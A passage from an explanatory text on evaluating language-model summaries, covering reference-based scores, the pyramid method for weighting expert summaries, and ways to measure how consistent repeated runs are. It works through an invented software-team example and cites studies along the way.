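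A larger comparison, *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 automatic scores on more than 1,500 summaries in seven collections, including scientific, governmental and legal texts. The word-matching scores ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or even negatively with human ratings. The study focused on evaluation without reference summaries, which are expensive to produce in specialist fields, so the result is evidence against word matching in general more than against any particular choice of reference.

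Reference scores do correlate with human grades in some tasks. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, ROUGE had a correlation of 0.68 with the grades that people gave 45 case solutions without knowing who had written them. The correlation was almost the same for the 30 human solutions as for the 15 by language models, though 15 texts are too few for a precise estimate. Reference scores may work better here because a legal case leaves the writer less freedom than a summary does. A good solution has to work through particular legal conditions and use the terms of the statute, because a paraphrase could change their meaning. A daily summary comes closest to this where the brief requires an exact date, name or amount, and an evaluator can check those directly.

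### Bad references and unfair ones

The references discussed so far have been competent summaries that happen to differ, but some references are bad, and a model that matches a bad one more closely will write a worse summary. The experts who rated the models for *SummEval* also rated the summaries published with the articles, which many studies had used as the standard. The published summaries scored 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while copying the first three sentences of the article scored 4.16 and 4.14. The published summaries were often bullet points run together, and some contained links or teasers for other articles. One ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

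Poor reference summaries can also distort the ranking of models. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) gradually replaced reference summaries with three random sentences from the source, and found that this affected how well ROUGE-1 agreed with human ratings of the systems.

A good summary can also be an unfair reference if its writer knew things that the model did not. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) examined physicians' summaries for 200 patients leaving hospital. A language model split these into 33,522 facts and looked for each one in the notes given to the summarising models. It found support for only 18.8%. Some of the rest may have come from conversations with the patient or from decisions made on the day of discharge. The check also did not accept facts that could be supported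 only by clinical inference from the notes.

A model that reproduced every supported fact and nothing else would therefore have recovered less than a fifth of the reference. One of the two models in the study, Llama-3.3-70B, matched about a third of the supported facts and 2% of the unsupported ones. A low score against the whole reference would penalize it both for missing two thirds of the supported facts, which is a real weakness, and for leaving out information it never had. ROUGE-L and BLEU made this worse because, for both models, they tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones.

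Expert summaries of a team's day carry the same risk. Suppose A heard over lunch that the unhappy customer had already met a competitor, and put it in the summary. A model given only the messages would have to make this up to match A's summary. Anyone who uses an expert summary as a reference should therefore run the same claim check on it as on a model's summary, and set aside the claims that the source does not support.

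### What a reference score can still do

Despite these problems, researchers still widely use reference scores. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is, if anything, slightly low, because some of the papers did not evaluate any summaries. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published between 2020 and 2025. They found that researchers usually used newer scores alongside ROUGE and BLEU rather than in place of them.

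People use reference scores partly out of habit, but the scores also have advantages. They are cheap to compute, and anyone with the same texts and settings can reproduce them. They can also detect real differences. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers and found that human summaries of the same paper scored higher against one another on ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore than the models' summaries did against human ones. By these measures, the human summaries resembled each other more than the models' summaries resembled them, but this does not show that the models' summaries were worse.

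Using many texts and several references makes rankings more stable. Chin-Yew Lin, who devised ROUGE, found in 2004 that extra references improved its agreement with human judges but that one was enough for the score to be effective, according to *SummEval*. Those tests involved older systems. The gaps between current models are often small, and one reference per text no longer seems sufficient. *References Matter* tested two ways of combining ROUGE scores from several references. On the SummEval articles, taking the best score required five to ten references to give rankings as stable as BERTScore gave with one. Averaging the scores worked better, and with more than three references, the average ROUGE-L gave more stable rankings than BERTScore.

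Using the average instead of the best score also changes the ranking in the software team's example. M1's best score against the three experts is 4 units, while each expert's best score against the other two is 3, so M1 still appears to beat everyone. With averages, M1 gets (4 + 2 + 2)/3, or 2.7, and ranks below the experts, who each get 3. Averaging reduces the influence of any one expert but does not remove it. M4 averages 3.7 and beats all the experts, partly because one of the three references is A, whose choice of content it shares. Against B and C alone, M4 averages 3, the same as an expert.

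Embedding-based scores are generally steadier too, with exceptions such as BERTScore's tau of 0.17 on GUMSum. But they give most texts similar scores. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a study of story generation, BERTScore ranged only from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10 across 32 set-ups, while judge models' scores ranged from 3.3 to 9.4. The two methods still ranked the set-ups fairly similarly. BERTScore's inventors suggested stretching the scale by setting the average score of unrelated sentence pairs to zero. This leaves the ranking unchanged but makes figures from different studies hard to compare. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) gives GPT-4o's summaries a BERTScore of 0.41 against SummEval's eleven references, while *References Matter* gives the same model about 0.90 on the same collection. The prompts may also have differed, but the difference in scale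 probably explains most of the gap.

A fixed reference is most useful for noticing that a system has changed. The team could keep a few old days with their expert summaries and run the model on them after every update. With A as the key, the four runs recover 4, 4, 4 and 5 units. If a new version recovered only one, somebody should look at its summaries before the team leader relies on them. B or C would have made an equally good key, but that matters little for this purpose as long as the key stays the same.

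*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) used fixed references in this way to compare three OpenAI models. The reference for one meeting was defective and contained nothing to check. Leaving that meeting out raised every model's averages slightly but did not change the models' ranking. The ranking did depend on the measure, since GPT-5.1 had the highest coverage and the lowest accuracy, and GPT-4.1 mini had the reverse. Models lost some of their accuracy by giving details that the less detailed references lacked, so low accuracy did not always mean that a model had contradicted the reference.

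An alarm of this kind shows only that something has changed. If an update made the model choose the same content as B, its score with A as the key would fall from 4 to 3, even though the summary would now include the customer that the brief requires. Other changes leave the score the same. M3 replaces M1's office closure with the security review, but A mentions neither, so both runs recover 4 units. M1, M2 and M3 all leave out the customer, and a team that watched only for sudden drops would miss this fault because it was there from the start.

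## Collect several expert summaries and weight their content

The software team's model scored well when expert A's summary was the key but poorly when C's was. An evaluator can avoid choosing between A and C by using every expert's summary and giving each content unit a *weight* equal to the number of experts who included it. A unit that only one expert included still counts a little, but units that all of them included count most.

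### Commissioning the summaries

Counting experts this way makes sense only if they all did the same task, with the same messages, brief, length limit and instructions. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists commented on summaries of medical literature, and many of their complaints were about the angle the summaries took. One comment reads "I was looking for an APPROACH and not therapy", and in another, a specialist called a sample "oddly surgery-heavy". Experts who have to guess which angle to take will disagree for reasons unrelated to the day's events.

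Clear instructions seem to make different writers' summaries more similar. Of the three collections in *References Matter*, GUMSum had the most similar human summaries, and the researchers suspected that its strict writing guidelines were the reason. The instructions should not name the events to include, however, because the experts' agreement would then only reflect what the evaluator had told them. The experts should also have the same length limit, because each unit in a summary is in effect a vote, and an expert with twice the room would cast twice as many.

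The experts should also work without seeing each other's summaries or the model's. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) measures the importance of people and things in a text by how many of five summaries mention them. The paper assumes that one writer's bias or chance omission will not recur systematically in the other summaries, but it may if the experts discuss the day before writing. Using a model to write some of the "expert" summaries is also risky, because model texts vary less than human ones, and *References Matter* warns that they could introduce biases.

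### How far experts disagree

In *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, van Halteren and Teufel (2003) collected 50 summaries of a BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Forty Dutch students and 10 researchers each condensed the report to roughly 100 words of their own. Van Halteren and Teufel had excluded another 20 student summaries for poor English or excessive length.

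Van Halteren and Teufel divided the summaries into *factoids*, which are content units that can be as small as one detail. "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: somebody arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. They split a piece of information only if some summary included one part without the other.

Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, but the whole collection contained 256. Few of them were widely shared:

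| Share of the 50 summaries | Factoids included by at least this share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 75% | 11 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 30% | 45 |

The three factoids that appear in every summary together mean "Fortuyn was murdered". To fill a 100-word consensus summary, the researchers needed all 45 factoids in the last row, including 26 that fewer than half of the writers had used.

The total of 256 factoids makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, because some of them state the same thing in more or less detail. For instance, 26 writers mentioned Fortuyn's outspokenness on immigration, and nine reported that he wanted to close the borders to immigrants. Another 87 factoids were not in the article and came from the writers' own knowledge or from misreadings, such as the false claim that the police arrested the suspect at the scene. This is another reason to run the claim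 check on expert summaries first.

The writers did not seem to divide into groups with different views of the story. When Van Halteren and Teufel looked for writers who had made similar choices, they found only a few small groups.

They also tested how much the choice of a single reference matters by ranking the 50 summaries against one of them and then against another. Two such rankings correlated at 0.20 on average, and individual pairs ranged from −0.51 to 0.85. The test used only one news report, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but a ranking that depends this much on the reference is of little use.

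### The pyramid method

In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) proposed using the disagreement itself to weight the content. They called the weighted list of units a *pyramid*, because a few units that everyone includes sit at the top and many that only one person includes form the base. The method has five steps:

1. Compare the expert summaries and mark passages that mean the same thing. Each shared meaning becomes a content unit with a short label. Split content that appears in only one summary into clauses.
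2. Give each unit a weight equal to the number of experts who included it.
3. Mark the units in the summary under evaluation. A unit that no expert included has weight 0.
4. Add up the weights.
5. Divide by the highest total possible for that number of units.

The result is the *pyramid score*:

P = (Σ i × Dᵢ) / Max(X)

Here Dᵢ is the number of units of weight i in the summary, X is the total number of units in it, and Max(X) is the sum of the X largest weights in the pyramid. The score runs from 0 to 1.

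Because of the last step, a very short summary can get full marks. Nenkova and colleagues therefore defined a *modified* score, which uses the average number of units in the expert summaries instead of X to calculate the denominator. In the software team's example, a summary that reports only the postponed release and the unhappy customer gets 6/6, or 1, on the original score but 6/12, or 0.5, on the modified one. The modified score seems fairer when the brief sets a length. When every summary has five units, the two scores are equal.

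The first and third steps require judgement, so two people can score the same summary differently. In a 2005 trial, Nenkova and colleagues had two annotators mark the same summaries for six topics, and their scores differed by about 0.06 on average. In the same trial, two assessors rated how well summaries from 25 automatic systems met the request. The systems' pyramid scores correlated with the two assessors' ratings at 0.77 and 0.86, about as well as the assessors' ratings correlated with each other (0.83), at least for those older systems.

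### Scores for the software team

The *overlap* of two summaries is twice the number of content units they share, divided by the total number of units in both. Any two of the team's experts share three units, so their overlap is 2 × 3 / (5 + 5), or 0.60. Together, the three experts produce this pyramid:

| Weight | Content units |
|---|---|
| 3 | Release postponed; customer threatens to leave |
| 2 | Payment bug; budget approved; login dispute |
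| 1 | New colleague; database moved; security review |
| 0 | Office closed; thanks for weekend work |

The five highest-weighted units total 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12. M1's units total 8, so its score is 8/12, or about 0.67.

The evaluator should score each expert against only the other two. The three-expert pyramid includes each expert's votes for the units in their own summary, so using it would give all three experts 11/12, or 0.92, which would be unfair to the model. With only B and C voting, the units in A's summary have weights of 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. The best possible total is 8, so A scores 0.75, as do B and C by the same calculation. To treat the model equally, the evaluator scores each run against the same three pairs of experts and averages the scores.

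| Summary | Against B and C | Against A and C | Against A and B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | – | – | 0.75 |
| B | – | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| C | – | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| M1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| M3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| M4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The average for the four runs is also 0.75, so by this measure the model selects content as well as an expert does. But summaries with equal scores can omit very different content. M3 leaves out the customer, which all three experts report, but matches their score by including more units of lower weight. For a team leader, news of the database would hardly make up for that omission. M1 and M2 also have equal scores, although M2 makes a false claim about the bug. The pyramid score therefore cannot replace the claim check or the brief's list of required content.

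It is also better to compare a model's score with an expert's 0.75 than with a perfect 1. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) did something similar for humanitarian situation reports, which are regular updates on a disaster for the people organising the response. He compared models with the average score of professional reports on a list of expected content. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, the professional reports averaged only 0.82 with Gemini as the judge model, even though the list came from those same reports.

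### How many experts are enough

Three experts are too few to tell M1 and M3 apart. M3 scores higher only because expert B mentioned the security review, and a fourth expert who mentioned the office closure instead would make their scores equal. Published estimates of how many summaries are enough range from about 5 to 40.

The high estimate comes from van Halteren and Teufel. They repeatedly drew two random sets of summaries, made a consensus summary from each, and compared the resulting rankings. The correlation averaged 0.40 for sets of five and 0.53 for sets of ten, and it reached 0.90 only with 95. Sets of ten drawn from the researchers' summaries alone had a higher correlation, 0.74. The estimate of 30 to 40 summaries is for reaching a correlation of around 0.90 with writers like these. It is an extrapolation, since the study had only ten such writers.

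A year later, in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, Teufel and van Halteren (2004) added 20 summaries of a second text, an article on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. This time they weighted each factoid by how many writers included it. The correlation passed 0.8 with 11 summaries and 0.9 with 19, and they lowered their estimate to between 20 and 30 summaries.

Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that four or five summaries were enough. They had ten summaries for each of three news topics, and they treated the scores from a nine-summary pyramid as correct. They counted how often scores from smaller pyramids led to a different judgment about which of two summaries was better, or whether they were equally good.

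| Summaries in the pyramid | Better summary scored clearly lower | Any wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 35% |
| 2 | 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% |

The middle column covers only pairs that really differed in quality according to the nine-summary pyramid.

The estimates differ mainly because the two teams set different standards for stability. Nenkova and Passonneau treated scores less than 0.06 apart as equal, whereas Teufel and van Halteren counted every change in the ranking. Nenkova and colleagues illustrate the difference with six systems that score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 with one set of experts and the same scores in reverse order with another. The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible, but the scores are all within 0.05 of each other, so the systems count as equal under the 0.06 threshold.

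Other differences between the studies probably contributed. Students wrote most of the Fortuyn summaries in a foreign language, while Nenkova and Passonneau recruited students with strong verbal skills. They also built their small pyramids from the same ten summaries as the nine-summary pyramid used to check them, which guarantees some agreement, so five summaries may be slightly too few.

The right number also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Teufel and van Halteren wanted to show developers exactly what a particular summary had missed, and they expected this feedback to be reliable only with 20 to 30 summaries of the same text. Few teams have that many people who know the reader. To choose between two models, an evaluator can use fewer experts per day over many days, because the experts' quirks should partly cancel out. For the same 60 summaries, five experts on each of twelve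 days would probably be more useful than 30 experts on each of two.

### Later versions and automation

Building a pyramid is slow, and later versions of the method leave out some of the steps. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 revision that no longer merges units with the same meaning or assigns weights. A 2023 version uses *atomic content units*, statements so small that splitting them further would not make them clearer. Annotators write these units from a reference summary and check which ones a new summary contains.

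The choice of unit size is still partly a matter of taste. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) made the rule stricter by turning each verb in the reference into questions and answers. "A British firm developed the vaccine" becomes one question about who developed something and another about what they developed. A summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets partial credit. Such partial matches occurred in 21% of cases. The method needs no expert annotators. Agreement between annotators on which answers a summary contained was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 earlier for atomic content units.

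QAPyramid matches content more precisely, but it uses a single reference and counts every question equally. This brings back the problem the pyramid was meant to solve, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may be biased when several selections of content are valid. For a daily summary, it seems better to keep several expert summaries and the weights, and to use the newer methods only to define and match units.

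Models can do some of this work. Nawrath and colleagues compared human-written units with units written by GPT-4, and with using each sentence of the reference as a unit. Sentences were nearly as good as human-written units for ranking whole systems. For scoring individual short summaries, human-written units gave a correlation of 0.70 with human pyramid scores, GPT-4's units gave 0.58 and sentences gave 0.37. The comparison slightly favours the human-written units, because the model that checked for matches was trained on units of that kind, and newer models may well write better ones. Still, daily summaries are short, so a person should at least review the units.

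Checking whether a summary contains a given unit seems easier to automate than writing the units. When people wrote the questions for QAPyramid and GPT-4o checked the answers, the ranking of ten systems almost matched the human one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.96. Tau fell to 0.73 when a model also wrote the questions. For individual summaries, the corresponding values were 0.63 and 0.55, so automatic scores for a single day remain rough.

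Some recent methods also use a model to judge what is important. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a competition for systems that search documents and write an answer. A model lists the content units for each question and labels them "vital" or "okay", and in one variant, human assessors edit the list. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) cites earlier research that combined several assessors' ratings to get finer grades. Rating a list takes an expert less time than writing a summary, but raters without a length limit can label almost everything vital, and they can't rate content that the list omits.

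*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) replaces the experts with models. A model extracts units from nine models' summaries of an article, a program groups units with similar meanings, and the size of each group becomes its weight. The method is meant to select good summaries for training smaller models, and on most measures the models trained this way did better than those trained with other ranking methods. As an evaluation, however, it would reward a model for missing the same things other models miss. If the team's four runs set the weights, the database move would get a weight of 4 and the customer's threat to leave would get only 1.

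*The Sum of All Summaries* (2026) also gives statements graded scores based on several summaries, because any single summary depends too much on its writer's subjectivity. Anyone using such scores should check who wrote the summaries. *GUM-SAGE* (2025) is a collection that scores people and things in a text by how many of five summaries mention them. Humans wrote all five summaries of each text in the test portion. In the training portion, according to *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), models wrote four of the five, so a high score there can simply mean that the models agreed.

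A team that can't commission new summaries every day could reuse a checklist. Kumar had a model label the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, then approved a final list of 15, including casualties, access problems and unmet needs. Such a list works for any day, but it shows only whether a summary covers a topic. On this list, the best models scored about as well as the professionals, but they reproduced only 5% to 11% of the official figures published the same day, largely because the social media posts they worked from did not contain them. The software team could usefully include "customer problems" on a checklist, but a summary could meet that item by mentioning a minor complaint.

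### When only one expert sees something important

Weighting by agreement can lower the score of an expert who notices what the others miss. Expert B is the only one to mention the security review, and scores 0.75 against A and C. If B had reported the budget instead, the score would have been 1.

The low weight is reasonable if A and C left the review out because they thought it unimportant. If they overlooked the message, the weight reflects how carefully they read rather than how much the review matters.

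Adding experts can correct some of these cases. In one of Nenkova and Passonneau's topics, on the airline PAL, a summary scored 0.76 against three others but only 0.52 against nine. One fact it missed was that the Philippine president had brokered an agreement to end a strike at the airline. This fact had a relatively low weight at first but turned out to be one of the most widely reported. A low weight from three experts is therefore weak evidence that something is unimportant. But adding experts won't help if only B knows that the team cannot release anything before the review.

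Once all the experts have finished, the evaluator can show them each unit that only one of them included, with the source passage but without the expert's name, and ask whether they would include it and what they would drop to make room. Suppose A and C would both add the security review, A in place of the database move and C in place of the new colleague. The review's weight rises to 3 and the best possible total to 13. M3 and M4, which had 0.75 and 0.92, now both score 10/13, or 0.77. The evaluator should do this before anyone sees the model's summaries. Experts who have seen a colleague's choice are no longer independent, so the evaluator should report the scores from both before and after this step.

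### When the experts are not equally good

Giving every expert one vote assumes they are equally able, which the Fortuyn study suggests can be wrong. Rankings based on the ten researchers' summaries correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for sets of ten student summaries. Van Halteren and Teufel attributed the gap to experience. The researchers may also have agreed more because they had similar backgrounds, which would not make their choices better for a reader. For example, three developers might all leave out the unhappy customer, and a fourth would probably do the same.

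Giving senior experts more votes would require someone to decide whose judgement counts, much as choosing a single key does. It seems better to select people in different roles who know the team and the reader, and give each of them one vote. If an expert scores far below the others, that is a reason to look more closely at their summary, but not to exclude it automatically. In the Kuwait study, the lowest-scoring human summaries were either very short or took an unusual angle, and a reader may need that angle.

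The evaluator can also leave out one expert at a time, as in the score table above, to see whether the result depends on that person. M4 scores higher than the other three runs whichever expert is left out. M3's lead over M1 disappears without expert B, so their pyramid scores are not a good basis for choosing between those two runs.

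## Measure consistency by generating the same summary again

The software team's model summarised the same messages four times with the same prompt, and the pyramid scores range from 0.67 for M1 and M2 to 0.92 for M4. The experts each score 0.75, so an evaluator who generated only one summary could have concluded that the model selects content better or worse than the experts, depending on the run. M4 is also the only run that mentions the customer who threatens to leave, so whether the model seemed to follow the brief would also have depended on which run the evaluator saw.

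### Why one run is too few

Evaluations usually score one summary per document, which can hide how much a model's summaries of the same document vary. Bhatnagar and colleagues had a small Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with a fixed prompt and default settings. The summaries' BERTScores against the article's reference summary ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The article and the reference stayed the same, so the whole range came from the way the model generates text.

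Averages over many items vary less. *MemCode* (2026), a paper about memory for AI agents, reports six repetitions of a test with 1,540 questions on long conversations. The share of correct answers varied by only 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. Scores varied more in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models support medical claims with exact quotations and reports three rounds for every model. GPT-5.4-mini got 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 on one of the scores. The three-round averages of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 were only 1.5 points apart on the same score, so a single round is an unreliable way to rank models that close together.

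To compare the average quality of two models, it is reasonable to test many days with only a few runs per day. But the team leader reads only one summary each day, and an average does not show how bad that summary can be. Finding rare faults takes many runs. If a model makes a mistake in one run out of ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%.

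### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) calls this intentional variation and gives the usual formula for the probability of token i:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

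Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model would choose the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, this share approaches 100%. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a different word early in a summary can change the content that follows.

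Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the output of hosted models still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can affect the order of additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at different times, which can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

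*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical noise hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In a daily summary, the tokens that determine which event is mentioned next probably fall in that middle range more often than the tokens that spell a customer's name.

A team that runs a model on its own servers can remove the noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. In tests with 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

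Users of hosted models have less control. Some services accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but Microsoft's *reproducible output* page warns that answers can differ even with the same seed and the same reported system configuration. Some newer models also prevent users from changing the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and an error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that a GPT-5 model rejects every value except the default of 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also replace a model without changing its name.

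### Setting up the runs

Two summaries count as runs of the same task only if the model received the same input. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes variation in the model from variation in everything around it, such as search results, stored memory and live data. A product that reads an inbox at 7:00 and again at 7:05 may find different messages. The evaluator should therefore save the exact text that reaches the model, including instructions and retrieved messages, and reuse it for every run. To test the whole product, the evaluator can keep the inbox unchanged and let the product search it on each run. The evaluator should report that result separately because it measures something different.

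Each run should start in a new session, because a model that can see its previous summary may copy it. The runs should use the same settings as the summaries the reader will receive, because consistency at temperature 0 is little evidence of consistency at temperature 1.

The evaluator should also fix the number of runs in advance and record any failures. In the customer feedback study described below, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi counted answers in an invalid format rather than asking again until the model produced a valid one. The evaluator compares every pair of valid runs for each day, averages the results for that day, and then averages the daily results. Pooling all the pairs would give more weight to days with more valid runs.

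Ten runs make 45 pairs but only ten independent pieces of evidence, since each run appears in nine pairs. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator should leave out or resample whole runs, not pairs. The evaluator should also record the model's exact name, the date, the prompt, the settings and the number of runs. Without these, nobody can tell later whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the test.

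### Three measures of consistency

The quickest measure converts each summary into an embedding and averages the similarity of all pairs. Bhatnagar and colleagues define it for k runs as:

S = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here sᵢ is the embedding of the whole summary from run i. For one news article, 100 summaries by the model Gemma 3 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.66 for Llama 3.2.

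This *mean pairwise similarity* needs no list of content units, but it is a crude measure. "The team has fixed the payment bug" and "The team has not fixed the payment bug" would probably score as very similar. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, treat such similarities only as a rough sign that two texts cover the same topics. When they had models fill in a questionnaire about a published simulation study, the average similarity between the models' answers and a human's was only 0.50, which they attributed largely to differences in style.

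*Theme churn* compares content directly. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, define it for runs i and j as:

churn = 1 − 2M / (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)

Kᵢ and Kⱼ are the numbers of themes in the two runs, and M is the number of themes that match. With content units as the themes, churn is one minus the overlap. It is 0 when both summaries contain the same units and 1 when they have none in common. Someone must first decide which units match, because two runs rarely use the same words.

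The third measure ignores how similar the texts are and looks at how much their quality varies. Bhatnagar and colleagues define the *stability coefficient* as one minus the largest gap between the scores of any two runs:

ε = 1 − max |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the score of run i on any quality measure from 0 to 1. The coefficient for a set of documents is the lowest of any document in the set. This is deliberately a worst case, which suits a reader who cares about the bad days. However, one strange run can determine the result. The coefficient can also fall but never rise as runs are added, so a model with 100 runs is at a disadvantage against one with five.

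### The software team's four runs

M1 and M2 contain the same five units, so their churn is 0. Every other pair of runs shares four units out of five, for a churn of 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. The mean churn across the six pairs is 1.0/6, or 0.17. The experts' overlap of 0.60 corresponds to a churn of 0.40. The stability coefficients in the table use the average pyramid scores from the previous section.

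| | Four model runs | Three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean churn | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Stability coefficient | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Summaries that mention the unhappy customer | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

The model is much steadier than the experts by churn but less steady by the stability coefficient, because the experts choose different content but all score 0.75. The last row matters more to the team leader than either measure. Three of the four runs omit the customer, whom every expert included and the brief requires. Churn gives the customer and the office closure equal weight, so M4's inclusion of the customer counts only as a difference from the other runs.

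The experts' 0.40 comes from comparing three people with each other, while the model's 0.17 comes from comparing runs of one model, so it is not quite fair to judge one against the other. A closer comparison would have expert A summarise the same day twice, but A would remember the first attempt.

Four runs also give imprecise estimates. The mean churn ranges from 0.13 to 0.20 depending on which run is left out. The share of runs that mention the customer is far less certain, because one run out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%. The evaluator knows that the model sometimes omits the customer, but needs more runs to estimate how often.

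### How much current models vary

Bagal and colleagues gave eight models 100 records of customer feedback and asked for the top five reasons why customers gave feedback, the top three problems, and the most important feature requests. Each model answered each question ten times. To be ranked, a model had to give at least nine valid answers to every question, and three of the eight did not.

Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent eligible model, with a churn of 0.616. At that churn, two lists of five themes share fewer than two themes on average. GPT-5.6 Sol followed at 0.706, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest churn, 0.877. Repeating the test with new runs of Fable 5 gave 0.552, so small differences in churn between models mean little, even with ten runs per question.

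These figures are far above the 0.17 of the invented example. This may be partly because feedback has no natural categories. A model can group complaints by product, cause or type of customer, and each grouping gives different themes. A day's events are more clearly separate, so churn for daily summaries may well be lower, though the study did not test that.

Bagal and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce churn, using Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records throughout. When the model read all the records at once, churn was 0.765, even though the prompt asked for standard labels and stable category boundaries. Splitting the records into ten batches and merging the results raised churn to 0.841. Churn was 0.104 with an agent that looked up a stored category scheme. An earlier step had already assigned each record to a theme, so every run used the same categories and counts.

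The gain is large, but the scheme was fixed during the test. Rebuilding it could produce different categories, in which case the instability would have moved to the step that builds the scheme. The scheme also didn't make the choice of examples more consistent. The records the agent cited for a theme changed about as much between runs (0.461, where 0 means no change) as those the model cited without a scheme (0.448).

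The software team could store a similar set of headings, such as releases, customers and bugs, and file each message under one of them before the model writes the summary. But counting messages per heading would be a poor way to choose content, because one message about a customer leaving can matter more than twenty about the budget.

### Matching and ranking can distort the result

To match themes automatically, Bagal and colleagues converted each theme's name into an embedding and allowed a match only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.82. Each theme could match at most one theme in the other run, so a single broad theme could not match several narrow ones. They also recalculated Fable 5's churn for the same answers with other thresholds:

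| Matching threshold | Churn, 100 records | Churn, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.357 | 0.439 |
| 0.82 | 0.552 | 0.623 |
| 0.90 | 0.812 | 0.814 |

At 100 records, the strictest threshold gives more than twice the churn of the loosest. A strict threshold treats rephrased themes as different, while a loose one can merge themes that a reader would keep apart. The software team's short lists would be just as sensitive to the threshold. If M1 has "release postponed" and M3 has "new release date", and the program doesn't match them, the shared units fall from four to three and the churn doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

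Churn is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule, and figures from studies with different rules can't be compared. Comparisons within one study are safer. For example, the agent with stored categories had lower churn than Fable 5 at every threshold, although strict matching gave it some advantage because it repeated its labels almost word for word. For daily summaries, it seems best to have a person check a sample of matches and non-matches, choose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes, and report the churn at thresholds just above and below it.

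Evaluators may also want to check whether runs put items in the same order. Bagal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, converted to a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse. Fable 5 scored 0.000 in the first test despite a churn of 0.616. This is possible because order can be compared only for themes that appear in both runs. If two lists of five share only two themes, and the same one comes first in both, the order counts as identical even though the other six entries have no match.

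A pair of runs with fewer than two matches has no order to compare, so it gets no rank score. At 1,000 records, only 72 of Fable 5's 135 pairs had a rank score. The average excluded the other 63, which were the least alike. A rank score should therefore always be reported with the churn and the share of pairs it covers. The team leader may find a direct check more useful, such as how often the most urgent item comes first.

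### Longer sources

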